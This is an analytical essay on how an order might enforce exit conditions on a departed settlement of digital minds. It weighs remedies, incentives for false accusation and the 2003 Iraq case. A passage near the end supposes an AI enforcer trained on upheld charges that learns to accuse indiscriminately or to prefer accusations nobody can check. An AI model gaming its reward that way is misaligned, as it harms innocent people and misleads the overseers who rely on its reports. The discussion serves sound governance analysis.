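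Settlers who want to leave could receive free transport and a choice of homes, either in the order or with another departed group. Opponents of the experiments then wouldn't have to share the penalties, which answers part of the objection about innocent people. The departures might also deprive the government of engineers it needs. But the minds would remain where they are, and the people who stay would probably be those most committed to the project. Some opponents would also stay because they have sick relatives or love the place, so the tribunal shouldn't treat everyone who stays as guilty.

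The remaining alternative is outside administration for a fixed period. Administrators would control the settlement's large computers and the ministries behind the experiments, while the settlers kept their courts, schools and local councils. The tribunal could appoint administrators from other departed groups, because if the accuser governed the settlement as enforcer, it would gain most of what reabsorption offers.

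The United Nations has run territories like this with mixed results. In January 1996 it began administering Eastern Slavonia, which Serb forces had taken from Croatia in 1991. The agreement limited the administration to one year, extendable once by another year, and the UN handed the region over to Croatia in January 1998. The handover avoided another battle, though many Serbs left. The case is a better precedent for the deadline than for the outcome, because the region lost its separate government.

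In 1999, the Security Council created a UN administration in Kosovo for one year, to continue after that unless the Council decided otherwise. Russia or any other permanent member could therefore veto ending it, and the mission still existed 25 years later, long after losing most of its authority. The settlers' agreement should reverse that default, so that the administration ends on a set date unless the tribunal finds new evidence that the experiments would resume.

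Even a short administration requires force if the government resists, and people may die. It would also be much less effective if most settlers sabotaged it. But it can remove the people in charge, search for hidden sites and hold an election, and the settlers would regain their independence if the tribunal turned out to be wrong.

### What a defender would have to show

A defender of permanent reabsorption would first need a ruling from judges the order doesn't control. They would have to find that the suffering is grave, continuing and proved to the fixed minimum standard. They would also have to find the settlement's government responsible, after it had been clearly told to stop and had a real chance to obey. A government that merely couldn't control a criminal gang should get help against the gang.

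The defender would then have to explain why each milder measure, including a temporary administration, had failed or was bound to fail. The Memel judges' requirement that no other means be available should apply to each measure separately, because an enforcer could otherwise try one weak sanction and claim to have tried everything. The tribunal would also need good reason to think that reabsorption would prevent more suffering than it would cause among innocent settlers. Returning the settlement to the order would achieve nothing, for example, if the order's own laws permitted similar experiments.

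The hardest requirement to meet would be showing that independence itself is the problem. A new government might keep the exit condition, and so might the same population a generation later. To justify a permanent remedy, anyone defending forced reabsorption would have to predict that no future government of the settlement could be trusted, and it is hard to imagine evidence for that.

The settlers might restart the experiments every time an administration ended. The tribunal could keep renewing the administration, but after 30 years of renewals the settlers could fairly say that they had lost their independence for good. Each renewal should therefore require stronger evidence than the last. Children born since the experiments should also be free to found their own settlement under the original exit condition.

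## How does the choice of remedy affect the temptation to invent violations?

Forced reabsorption would give the order everything the settlers had built, including their territory and their 50,100 chips. An order that wanted those things would have a reason to find a violation whether or not there was one. If the tribunal could only switch off the offending programs, a false charge would take the order time and effort and bring it very little.

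### Punishments that pay the punisher

A punishment that benefits somebody can look better than one that wastes resources. David Friedman's *The Case Against Efficient Punishment*, which restates his 1999 article "Why Not Hang Them All", begins by dividing the total cost of a punishment by the deterrence it produces. In an execution, the criminal loses a life and everyone else loses almost nothing, so the ratio is about one. Prison has a higher ratio, because the public pays for the prison on top of what the prisoner loses. A fine has a ratio of zero, because the state gains whatever the criminal loses.

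But this calculation leaves out how the punishment affects the people who impose it. Friedman, an economist, borrows an example from "The Jigsaw Man", a story by Larry Niven in which the state transplants executed criminals' organs into patients. That seems more efficient than an ordinary execution, because the criminal loses no more and somebody else gains a heart. But everyone who might one day need an organ now has a reason to favour more death sentences, and by the end of the story dangerous driving is a capital crime. Friedman once proposed that convicts who couldn't pay a fine should work it off. Someone replied that when colonial governments in Africa wanted a road, they found excuses to convict local people and sentenced them to build it.

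Reabsorption looks efficient by Friedman's ratio, because the order gains the territory that the settlers lose. Destroying the settlers' chips looks wasteful compared with confiscating them. But his argument suggests that the waste may be worthwhile, because nobody could gain the chips by framing a settlement. Someone who wanted the settlement weakened would still have a reason to frame it.

A profit motive can also change which real breaches an enforcer pursues. *Optimal Law Enforcement with a Rent-Seeking Government* (Garoupa and Klerman, 2002) compares a government that mainly wants revenue with one that wants to maximise social welfare. If offenders are wealthy enough, the revenue-seeking government is harsher on minor offences, such as parking violations, but laxer on major crimes. *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019) explains that punishing major crimes deters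 them, which would cut off the income.

Makowsky and colleagues also cite a federal investigation of the police in Ferguson, Missouri, where city officials routinely urged the police chief to raise more revenue through enforcement. African Americans faced 95% of the charges for "Manner of Walking in Roadway" between 2011 and 2013, and the investigators concluded that differences in how often people broke the law couldn't explain the burden on them.

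An enforcer that kept the fines might similarly penalise the settlers for every late record while leaving a large illegal data centre alone, because closing it would end the payments. With reabsorption, by contrast, the enforcer could benefit only once, so it might ignore small breaches until the settlement was worth taking.

### When does a false accusation pay?

Suppose an accuser knows that its charge is false. Let *p* be the chance that the judge believes it, *G* what the accuser gains if so, *c* the cost of making the accusation, and *L* the penalty if the lie is exposed. If every failed charge is exposed, lying pays on average when:

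*pG* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0

The table sets *c* at 5 and *L* at 10. As before, the units are invented.

| Remedy | Accuser's gain (*G*) | Result if an outside judge believes one false charge in five (*p* = 0.2) | Result if the accuser is the judge (*p* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine paid to a neutral fund | 0 | −13 | −5 |
| Fine the accuser keeps | 20 | −9 | +15 |
| Forced reabsorption | 100 | +7 | +95 |

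With an outside judge, only reabsorption makes lying worthwhile. A one-in-five chance of gaining 100 is worth 20, which is more than the cost of 5 plus the average penalty of 8. To deter the lie, the penalty *L* would have to exceed 18.75, even if every failed charge were exposed as a lie. If three-quarters of failed charges passed for honest mistakes, *L* would have to exceed 75. A false claim that a program suffers would be easy to pass off as a mistake.

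An accuser who is also the judge faces no penalty for lying, because no one else can expose the lie. Lying is then profitable even if the remedy is only a fine that the accuser keeps. The founders of an order therefore have to choose the judge and the remedy together. They might let the enforcer rule on its own accusations if it gained nothing from winning, but an independent judge may not be enough protection when the accuser could gain a whole settlement. With these numbers, a false charge that could lead to reabsorption is profitable if the accuser has more than about a 14% chance of fooling the judge.

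An accuser can gain more by threatening a charge than by bringing it. In the earlier example, reabsorption did 180 units of harm to an innocent settlement. A 20% chance of that is as bad as a certain loss of 36, so innocent settlers might pay up to 36 to have the case dropped. The accuser would gladly accept, since it could expect only 7 from a hearing. Friedman describes police using similar pressure on a driver who is carrying $50,000 to buy a house. They seize the cash as suspected drug money. If he lets them keep it, they have no need to charge him, but if he goes to court to get it back, they will charge him with drug dealing.

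Removing every gain would also discourage true charges, because even these take resources to bring. If *G* is zero, an enforcer that cared only about its own payoff would never accuse anyone. Suppose a true charge has a 90% chance of success and carries no penalty if it fails. Bringing it is then worthwhile once *G* is above about 5.6, while inventing a charge is worthwhile only if *G* is above 65. So with this outside judge, a reward of 20 encourages true charges without encouraging false ones. If the judge believed half of all false charges, the threshold for inventing one would fall to 20. If the accuser were the judge, any reward large enough to make a true charge worthwhile would also make a false one worthwhile.

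Economists have noticed the same problem in paying human officials. Polinsky and Shavell (2001) point out that rewards for reporting violations make officials less willing to take bribes, because ignoring a violation means losing the reward. But high rewards also give officials more reason to frame innocent people. The order could avoid much of this by giving the enforcer a fixed budget for investigations, regardless of what the investigations find.

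Strict rules of procedure also make lying less rewarding. Lawyers usually defend these rules on the ground that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Hylton and Khanna (2004), in *A Public Choice Theory of Criminal Procedure*, think this is only part of the explanation and that the rules mainly restrain prosecutors and others who would use the criminal law for their own ends. A high standard of proof makes it harder to convict on a false charge, which lowers *p*. The rule against trying someone twice for the same offence stops a prosecutor from repeating a charge until it succeeds. Without this rule, an accuser with a 20% chance each time would have a 67% chance of winning at least once in five independent attempts.

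Hylton and Khanna also report evidence from several countries that protections for defendants reduce corruption. If they are right, the standard of proof should depend on what the accuser stands to gain as well as on how much harm a mistake would do. Reabsorption needs a very high standard on both grounds.

An accuser who stands to gain may also do harm without lying. It might search harder for evidence of guilt than of innocence, or treat every ambiguous sign of distress as real. In the earlier example, 28% of the enforcer's alarms were right. If its interest in the result led it to flag 20% of innocent groups instead of 5%, it would accuse 196 of them along with the 19 cheats, and only 9% of its alarms would be right.

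### Paid punishers in the laboratory

Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, tested what happens when people earn money by punishing. One player receives $20 and either keeps it all or splits it equally with a second player. A third player, the punisher, can then take $5 or $10 away from the first, and nobody else receives that money. In one experiment, 668 people played 12 rounds, and in four of those rounds the punisher earned five cents for each punishment.

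Paid punishers punished selfish players 72% of the time, compared with 51% for unpaid punishers. They also punished players who had shared fairly 23% of the time, compared with 8% for unpaid punishers. A five-cent bonus thus nearly tripled the rate of unjust punishment, even though the punishers could see what each player had done. They didn't have to invent a violation or convince a judge, so the experiment resembles the case where the accuser judges its own charge.

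People shared less as soon as they faced paid punishers, before anyone had been punished. In a one-round version with 950 people, the average payouts imply that about 58% of players shared when there was no punisher, 59% when there was an unpaid one, and 49% when there was a paid one. Alam and Rai also ran eight rounds with simulated punishers that always punished selfishness and never punished sharing. Sharing increased over time, but players who thought the punisher was paid still shared less than the others. The settlers might likewise distrust an enforcer that stood to gain their territory, even if it had never accused anyone falsely.

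Cooperation recovered when the researchers told some players, in an experiment with 1,011 people, that the punisher could take money only from someone who had kept the full $20. Players shared more under both kinds of punisher, but especially under paid ones. The nearest equivalent for the settlers would be an enforcer that couldn't carry out a remedy until an independent tribunal had found a breach. But the players could rely on the experimenters to enforce the rule, and the settlers might have nobody to do that.

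Most people don't seem to expect the problem. When 399 people in the role of the second player could choose their punisher, 42.5% chose a paid one, 24.5% an unpaid one and 33% none. Those who chose a paid punisher with the larger penalty could expect to earn $4.73, compared with $5.84 with no punisher. Citizens of an order might similarly vote to reward their enforcer for results and get less compliance.

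Other experiments help explain why. Xiao (2013), in *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience*, found that when people know an enforcer can profit from punishing, they stop taking punishment as a sign that someone broke a norm, and it influences their behavior much less. If the order took over a settlement and kept its computers, other departed groups might conclude only that the order wanted the computers, and not that the settlement had broken its exit conditions.

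In *Norm-Signalling Punishment*, Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022) had 883 people play a game in groups of three. One player chose between a project that paid everyone £8 and one that paid the chooser and one other player £12 each and the third player £6. Another player could discourage the unequal choice by attaching a £2 fee to it, which both players who gained from it would pay. The player who received £6 was the one who set the fee in one version and a bystander in the other.

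When the fee protected a bystander, it raised the share of people choosing the equal project from 38.5% to 55.4%. When it protected the person who set it, the share rose only from 47.2% to 47.9%, and 13.4% of choosers picked the equal project without the fee but the unequal one with it, compared with 4.1% when the fee protected a bystander. The chooser's own payoffs were the same in both versions. So the settlers may respond better to a penalty that plainly exists to protect the minds in the data centre than to an equally large one that enriches the order. However, the fee was too small to make selfishness unprofitable, and a penalty that threatened the settlement's survival might force compliance whatever its purpose.

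A punisher may abuse the role even without a bonus. In *Abuse of power*, Hoeft and Mill (2024) put 384 people into groups of four and gave one member of each group the power to punish for all 30 rounds. Everyone received 20 tokens per round and could put any number of them into a common pot, which paid each member half a token for every token in it. If all four contributed everything, each earned 40 tokens. A punisher who forced the others to contribute everything but kept their own tokens would earn 50.

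Hoeft and Mill defined abuse as penalising someone who had contributed more than the punisher. Of the 96 punishers, 83.3% did this at least once. Once in 30 rounds is a low threshold, and some of them may have been trying to get a reluctant group to start contributing. But in the groups where members couldn't see what the punisher contributed, more than 70% of punishers did it in over 10 rounds. This was hypocrisy rather than false accusation, since the victims had contributed less than the full amount. The settlers might face the same double standard if the enforcer punished them for programs that the order also ran.

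Letting everyone see each contribution cut the average amount of abuse from 8.54 tokens to 4.03 when punishers had enough power to wipe out the others' earnings. When punishers had less power, the difference wasn't statistically significant. The first result is modestly encouraging for the settlers, whose enforcer would have overwhelming power. It gives them some reason to ask the enforcer to publish how it treats similar programs inside the order.

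### Police who keep what they seize

Better evidence about larger sums comes from American policing. Under civil forfeiture, police can take property they suspect is connected to a crime, often without the owner being convicted. *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives* (Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski, 2017) studies a 1984 federal law that lets local police receive up to 80% of the proceeds. One Missouri police chief, quoted by Makowsky and colleagues, called the money "pennies from heaven".

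*Finders Keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson, 2004) compared county budgets with records of seizures in five states during the 1990s and federal figures for the rest of the country. Counties often cut a police department's budget after it seized property. They cut roughly a dollar or more for each dollar seized through the federal programme, so the police gained little from those seizures. They cut less for seizures under state law, perhaps 25 to 40 cents per dollar, though that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. Police seized more where they actually got to keep the proceeds.

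A rule about who receives a fine may therefore have little effect if somebody can redirect the money later. The order could pay fines into a supposedly neutral fund and then use the fund to buy the enforcer more computers. It could also cancel the enforcer's gain from confiscating chips by cutting its computing budget each time. Baicker and Jacobson found that spending on courts and prisons rose by about 80 to 95 cents for each dollar of seizures. If the settlers' fines paid for the tribunal, the judges would also have a reason to convict.

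Makowsky and colleagues used data on 31 million arrests by 4,874 police departments in 36 states between 2002 and 2012. They looked at how arrests changed with local budget deficits, which put departments under more pressure to raise money, and compared this change between states where police keep at least half of what they seize and states where they don't. Simply comparing arrests between the two groups of states would prove little, because the states may differ in many other ways.

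Larger deficits were associated with more drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people in states where police could keep seized property, relative to states where they couldn't. Drug arrests of white people showed no such pattern. The main estimates suggest that, as deficits grew, arrests of Black and Hispanic people fell where police couldn't keep the property and held roughly steady or rose slightly where they could. This still suggests that money influenced whom the police arrested, but the effect is less dramatic than a wave of extra arrests.

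Makowsky and colleagues' explanation of which crimes are most vulnerable fits the settlers' case uncomfortably well. Police usually learn of a murder because somebody reports it, so they can't easily make more murder arrests just by trying harder. Drug offences rarely have a victim who complains, so the number of arrests depends largely on where the police look. Minds on a server can't easily report a crime either, so the enforcer can choose which settlements to investigate. The researchers also expect police to avoid groups that can cause them political trouble, so an enforcer looking for profit would prefer a rich settlement with few allies.

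None of this shows that police invented crimes, since many of the people they arrested were presumably guilty. Profit may even have encouraged useful work. Gilna's *Asset Forfeiture Distorts Police Priorities* reports that the study of the 1984 law found that it contributed to a 17% fall in crime. But a later study of five states, the Institute for Justice's *Does Forfeiture Work* (2021), found no sign that more forfeiture money helped police solve crimes or reduce drug use. It also found that forfeitures increased when local economies did badly. The Institute is a law firm that campaigns against forfeiture, so its conclusion is unsurprising, but the link with weak local economies matches the other research.

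The Michigan agency behind MiDAS also collected large penalties from people it had wrongly accused, though there is no evidence that the money caused its mistakes.

### What could an AI enforcer gain?

An AI enforcer might have no use for money, and nobody seems to have tested what would tempt one. But even if it had nothing to gain, the people or institutions that control it could want a settlement's land or computing power. They could get convenient accusations without ordering it to lie, by telling it to watch rich settlements more closely or by delaying fixes to a test they knew produced false alarms there.

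The enforcer might also gain a wider mandate. If departed groups never broke their conditions, the order could reasonably cut back its surveillance, whereas a series of serious violations would support calls for more sensors and broader search powers. This gain comes from the finding of guilt itself, so paying the fines to a neutral fund wouldn't remove it. The experiments offer little evidence about motives like this. In a 2011 online discussion of her study, Xiao wondered whether the results would differ for punishers who wanted a reward other than money.

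A third possibility is that training itself rewards accusations. Developers often train an AI system by scoring its actions and reinforcing those that score well. Suppose the enforcer earns one point for each charge the tribunal upholds and loses nothing for a failed one. Its best policy is then to accuse everybody. If it loses nine points for a failed charge, an accusation is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 90%. But the enforcer still earns points for any charge the tribunal upholds, true or not. It could learn to prefer accusations that nobody can check, even if nobody intended this and the enforcer had no wish for power.

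Developers could instead score the enforcer on test cases where they know the answer. They might hide an undeclared machine in one practice data centre and leave another in order, then penalise false alarms as well as missed violations. This would work for conditions about records and machines, but not for suffering itself, because developers have no test cases where they know the answer.

In one respect, an AI enforcer might be easier to keep honest than a police department. Its designers choose what to reward in training, and they could choose not to reward it for successful accusations. The settlers would need access to the training records to verify this.

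The exit agreement can also reduce what the order gains from each remedy:

| Remedy | What the accuser could gain | How to reduce the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The settlers' secrets | Inspectors report only the result of an agreed test |
| Fine | Money | The fine pays for the care of the affected minds |
| Confiscation | Computing power | An independent body stores or destroys the chips |
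| Temporary administration | Control of the settlement | Other departed groups supply the administrators |
| Forced reabsorption | The whole settlement | Hardly possible |

The order can still benefit from penalties despite these protections. If it looks after the rescued minds, for example, a fine that pays for their care might just replace money it would have spent anyway. Someone independent should track where the money and the chips go.

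Reabsorption is different because the remedy itself gives the settlement to the order. The tribunal could give the territory to another departed group instead, but that would break up the settlement without returning it to the order. It would also give the neighbours a reason to make accusations.

### Remedies that are too weak or too frightening

A penalty can be severe even if the accuser gains nothing from it. The cheating firm in the earlier example needed to face a penalty above 50, so a fine of 60 would deter it whether the money went to the enforcer or to a neutral fund. Founders who fear false accusations would usually do better to change who receives the penalty than to keep every penalty small, which would leave the minds in the data centre with little protection.

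This won't work if the accuser benefits from harm to the accused. An order that saw the settlement as a rival could gain from a large fine even if it received none of the money. Lower penalties would reduce that temptation but would also deter less real cheating, unless inspectors got better at catching it.

Severe remedies may also lead innocent settlers to hide their machines or arm themselves for fear of reabsorption. If they expect a false charge with a 20% chance of success, they could rationally spend up to 36 units on hiding to avoid it. But hiding makes them look guilty. In the model, if it raises the judge's chance of believing a false charge from 20% to 40%, the accuser's expected profit from a charge that leads to reabsorption rises from 7 to 29, which gives the order more reason to frame them.

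Weapons would instead increase the accuser's losses from taking over the settlement. If they added 8 units to those losses each time the tribunal ordered a takeover, they would reduce the average gain from a false charge by only 1.6, because the order would have to fight just one time in five. They would probably add much less against an overwhelmingly strong enforcer, and they could frighten the order into acting sooner. The settlers would be safer if the agreement ruled out reabsorption for ordinary breaches, because they would then have less to fear from letting inspectors in.

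A severe remedy can tempt the settlers, as well as the enforcer, to make false accusations. Suppose the settlers are guilty and facing reabsorption, and they claim that the enforcer forged the evidence. Assume the tribunal has a 10% chance of believing them, keeping their independence is worth 100 to them, the claim costs 2 to make, and the penalty for a failed claim is 5. They then gain 3.5 on average by lying. If they faced only a fine of 20, the same lie would lose them 4.5 on average.

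Compensation could make this worse. If the tribunal also paid the settlers 50 units whenever it decided that the enforcer had invented a charge, the lie would be worth 8.5 to settlers facing reabsorption and slightly profitable even for those facing the fine. The settlers should recover their losses from a false accusation, but any further penalty on the enforcer should not be paid to them.

Heavy penalties for failed counter-accusations would be risky too. Settlers whom the enforcer had framed might struggle to prove it, because the enforcer would control most of the surveillance records. The tribunal should penalise settlers who forged evidence or knew their claim was false, but not those who failed to prove it.

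## What could stop a powerful enforcer from acting on a false accusation?

A penalty for false accusations deters only an accuser that somebody else can punish. In March 2003 the United States and Britain led an invasion of Iraq to remove banned weapons, nearly all of which Iraq had destroyed years earlier. They invaded even though they had made the accusation in public, UN inspectors had spent months in Iraq checking it, and most members of the UN Security Council hadn't agreed to a war.

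### Who could declare Iraq in breach?

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes as a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq was therefore under something like exit conditions, although it had brought them on itself by invading Kuwait. On 8 November 2002, the Council unanimously passed *S/RES/1441 (2002)*, usually known as Resolution 1441, which declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it "a final opportunity to comply" under tougher inspections.

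The wording of Resolution 1441 was a compromise. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*, France and Russia thought the original American and British draft made it too easy to start a war, so the final text sent reports of further breaches back to the Council, which would then meet to "consider the situation". The text also warned of "serious consequences". *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply*, from the American Society of International Law, explains that people widely understood this phrase to include force. The resolution did not settle whether the Council had to approve the use of force or only discuss it.

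Inspectors returned on 27 November after a four-year absence. In January their head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, told the Council that Iraq had opened every site they wanted to see, promptly in all but one case, but needed to do more on substance (UN News, *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'*, 2003). On 7 March he said checking the remaining questions would take "not years, nor weeks, but months". The same day Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspectors, reported no evidence that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for anything except rockets (PBS, 2003). The United States had said they were for enriching uranium. According to the United Nations summary, other speakers at that meeting insisted that Iraq was disarming only because of the threat of war.

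The United States and Britain had meanwhile drafted a second resolution, which accused Iraq of false statements in its weapons declaration (CBS News published the text). They gave up on it when they couldn't find enough votes, and Britain then argued that it had never needed one. According to *Iraq and the Use of Force* (Cryer and Simester, 2006), Britain reasoned that the ceasefire had only suspended the Council's 1990 authorisation of force to free Kuwait. On this argument, Iraq's material breach revived that authority once the Council had met to consider the matter, even if the Council decided nothing.

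Most international lawyers in Britain had read Resolution 1441 differently, partly because it lacked the phrase "all necessary measures", which the Council usually uses to authorize force. The United States and France had both said when it passed that it contained no hidden triggers for war. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a senior British government lawyer, resigned over the argument.

The settlers could face the same problem. If a tribunal found them in breach but couldn't agree on a remedy, the enforcer might claim that the finding revived the authority it had over them before they left. Their exit agreement should rule this out by requiring a separate, explicit decision before anyone uses force.

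### Error, exaggeration and invention

The invading countries searched Iraq for more than a year and found no active weapons programmes. The American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. Troops found decaying chemical shells from before 1991, but these weren't the weapons the two governments had described.

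Part of the accusation was an honest mistake. American intelligence analysts believed the aluminium tubes were for centrifuges, although specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. Iraq had also obstructed inspectors for years, which made it look guilty. Some intelligence services in countries that opposed the war, including Germany's, also suspected Iraq had kept banned weapons.

Governments then exaggerated their intelligence. The British government claimed in a dossier that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining that this referred to short-range battlefield weapons. In 2016 the official British inquiry into the war, led by John Chilcot, concluded that the government had presented its intelligence with more certainty than the evidence justified.

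Some of the evidence was also invented, though not necessarily by the accusing governments. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile germ factories, and the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the claim to the Security Council. The engineer admitted in 2011 that he had made it up to help bring down Saddam Hussein. Somebody also forged documents about uranium from Niger. An American commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, but it had no mandate to examine how politicians used those judgments.

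An enforcer could act on an error, an exaggeration or an invention. Independent experts with access to the data centre might catch an error. Publishing the evidence along with the doubts about it would make exaggeration harder. Somebody has to trace each claim to its source to catch an invention, since exiles who want to overthrow the settlement's government could feed the enforcer false stories, as Curveball did to Germany.

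### Making accusers answer for their claims

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose a way to make such accusers more careful. Their proposal covers attacks meant to stop a harm that is neither happening nor imminent. A state that wanted to launch one would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to let an impartial body review the results afterwards. If the Council blocked the attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with its own rules of accountability.

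The later review would check whether the state's claims were accurate and its use of force proportionate. If not, the state would face sanctions and lose much of its power to make decisions in any territory it had occupied. States that had opposed a justified attack would also face sanctions, which might include helping to pay for reconstruction.

A strong state might refuse to pay, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it hand over assets to a neutral holder beforehand. The 1981 agreements that ended the Iran hostage crisis worked this way. Iran put $1 billion into a security account to pay any claims that Americans won against it, and promised to top the account up if the balance fell below $500 million.

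The deposit needed to deter a false charge depends on whether the accuser can keep what it takes. Suppose a settlement is worth 100 units to the order, and a review has a 60% chance of exposing a false charge. If the order keeps the settlement whatever the review finds, only a deposit above 167 units makes lying unprofitable on average. If it must return the settlement when the false charge is exposed, 67 units is enough, ignoring anything it gains in the meantime.

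A review also needs evidence. The searchers in Iraq could look for weapons, but if the enforcer wiped the settlement's data centre, nobody could find out later what had run there. The enforcer should have to preserve the programs, and the reviewers should treat unexplained destruction of evidence as a reason to rule against the enforcer. Even with the programs intact, the reviewers might be unable to tell whether any had suffered.

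Holding opponents to account seems fair to the minds in the data centre, because blocking a rescue can do as much harm as launching a needless war. But it could also frighten doubters into approving weak charges. In early 2003 it was reasonable to ask for a few more months of inspections, whether or not the weapons later turned up. The reviewers should penalise people who lied about the evidence or hid it, but not people who asked for more evidence.

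### Objections to the proposal

The philosopher Steven Lee argues in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) that a good procedure isn't enough to justify a preventive attack. He says that anyone defending such an attack must also explain how the target could be morally liable for aggression it hasn't yet committed, and he thinks Buchanan and Keohane fail to do so. Defensive force is also rarely a last resort before the aggression has begun.

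Buchanan and Keohane draw on the law of conspiracy, under which people can be guilty of a crime before anyone has carried out the plan. Buchanan later argued that someone who wrongfully imposes a terrible risk on others has already done something wrong. *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), Buchanan and Keohane's reply to Lee, still rests their case on an appropriate institutional process.

Lee treats rescuing the victims of a government's abuses as a different matter, so his objection has little force if the settlers' programs are suffering now. It would be strong if the enforcer only predicted that the settlers would create suffering minds next year, because they could still change their plans. A very capable enforcer might be tempted to act on its forecasts.

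In *Grasping neither war nor peace*, political scientist Benjamin Banta (2018) accepts for the sake of argument that a preventive war can count as self-defence, then imagines that the 2003 invasion of Iraq had followed the proposed rules. He concludes that the rules would probably not have prevented enough of the resulting harm to make the war proportionate. The people of a conquered country can't know that the invader will respect their rights. They also have good reason to resent an attack over something their government might have done, and they would resent it even if the accusation were accurate and the invasion careful.

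This applies to the settlers too, though less strongly if the enforcer only enters one building, removes the minds and leaves. A review that only checks whether the charge was true would miss most of what Banta worries about. The reviewers should return after a year or two and count the harm done since.

Other critics Banta discusses think the scheme would need something close to a world government to make powerful states obey. Buchanan answers that even powerful states want credibility and allies, so they have reasons to accept the rules. The order already has something like a world government, but that body also makes the accusations and might not need allies.

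### Does having to give a good reason restrain an aggressor?

Many lawyers oppose a legal right to invade a country to stop atrocities because they fear aggressors would use it as a pretext. In 1938 Hitler accused Czechoslovakia of mistreating its German minority while he prepared to take its territory.

Goodman (2006), in *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War*, argues that legalising humanitarian intervention could in important respects discourage wars with hidden motives. A government that wants its neighbour's land but claims to be rescuing people has to persuade its own voters and officials. Some of them will believe the claim and judge the government by it. If the neighbour then stops the abuses, the government will find it harder to justify going to war.

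Leaders are sometimes constrained by their own rhetoric. Goodman cites an account of Lord Palmerston, the nineteenth-century British statesman, who sometimes felt bound to act on rhetoric that his supporters believed more than he did. That rhetoric made him less willing to compromise for peace, so Goodman's argument depends on humanitarian rhetoric being easier to back down from than rhetoric about territory or national honour.

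Goodman supports this with studies of military disputes between 1816 and 1992. When a major power confronted a minor one, the probability of war was about 48% if the dispute was over territory and 12% if it was over who should govern. A state that had to present its ambitions as a rescue might therefore end up in the less dangerous kind of dispute. But none of the studies measured humanitarian disputes separately, and Goodman calls the inferences speculative. States may also fight more over land because they want it more, in which case changing the stated reason wouldn't change that.

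The legal scholar Jane Stromseth, whom Goodman quotes, argues the opposing case that a state determined to use force will look for a legal theory, and each new permitted reason gives it another to try. More than 133 states, with about 80% of the world's population, had rejected a right of humanitarian intervention in the five years before Goodman wrote.

Iraq gives each side some support. Few Americans told pollsters they would favour an invasion just to save Iraqis from Saddam Hussein, so a government that could offer only that reason might have struggled to start the war. However, a government isn't really bound by its first reason if it can change it during the war. Cryer and Simester describe how British ministers put more weight on the benefits to Iraqis once the war had begun, although they never made this their legal case.

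The exit agreement could require the enforcer to name one violation at the start and stop once it had dealt with it. If the enforcer entered the settlement to free suffering minds and found none, it would have to leave, even if it discovered that the settlers were breaking another condition. It could bring the new charge to the tribunal afterwards.

Dorf on Law's *Humanitarian Intervention* (2026), a comment on the American war against Iran, accepts that a rescue can be justified whatever the rescuer's motive, but adds that the real motive usually affects how the war is fought. An enforcer that wanted the settlers' chips might secure the machines before helping the minds.

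Goodman's mechanism also needs an audience whose support the aggressor depends on. An AI enforcer with its own weapons and factories might not care whether anyone believed it. An article published by DAWN, a human rights organisation, points out that whether such interventions are a good idea depends partly on how likely states are to use force for genuinely humanitarian reasons. The settlers would have little way of knowing how likely an enforcer that answers to nobody was to act for those reasons. For them, Stromseth's fear seems better founded than Goodman's hope, and a short list of permitted reasons is safer.

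### Safeguards in the draft superintelligence treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains an explicit rule against pretexts. Article XII permits force as a last resort against the development of superintelligence, but forbids countries to use that threat as an excuse for taking territory, changing a government, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims. It also bans annexation and permanent occupation. A similar rule in the exit agreement would prohibit forced reabsorption.

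A country that uses force must publish a statement when it begins, or as soon as security allows. The statement must explain the protective purpose, identify the activities and assets under attack, set out the conditions for stopping, and promise to stop when they are met. If Britain and the United States had published a similar statement in 2003, they would have had to specify when the operation would be complete, and the failure to find weapons would have been more embarrassing.

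But the country doesn't have to publish its evidence, and the evidence was the weakest part of the case against Iraq. Temporary occupation also has no deadline. The action must end if the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, but the United States and China can each veto decisions by the coalition's technical body. Either could presumably block a certificate that would end its own operation.

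Other countries promise not to retaliate against measured actions that meet the article's requirements. That makes escalation less likely when the threat is real. But if the threat isn't real, the victim would be under pressure to accept the attack until the Executive Council had reviewed it. If the attacker were the United States or China, it would help judge its own attack.

Buchanan and Keohane see the same difficulty with the Security Council, where an invader might veto the review of its invasion. Adapting an idea from the lawyer Thomas Franck, they propose that the Council could decide in advance to treat votes about the review as procedural, because procedural votes can't be vetoed and any nine of the 15 members can pass them. This wouldn't work on the treaty's two-member Council, because excluding the attacker would leave its main rival as the only judge. The draft treaty would need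 reviewers from outside the Council, as would any order in which the enforcer was one of only two or three powers.

Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, after Iraq obstructed inspectors, as a precedent for using force. But Iraq had by then destroyed nearly all the weapons at issue, so its obstruction was poor evidence that it was hiding them.

### An enforcer that nobody can punish

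Sanctions, deposits and reviews work only if someone can penalize the enforcer when it is wrong. Russia ignored an order from the International Court of Justice to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, and an enforcer stronger than everyone else combined could ignore a tribunal even more easily. The restraint would therefore have to be part of how the enforcer works.

*Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes AI agents that loyally follow their government's instructions but refuse any that would break a particular treaty. Two governments could agree on a treaty and configure their agents to obey it. Each could then trust the other's promises more, with less intrusive monitoring of the other's instructions to its agents. The proposal also aims to stop agents from looking for loopholes.

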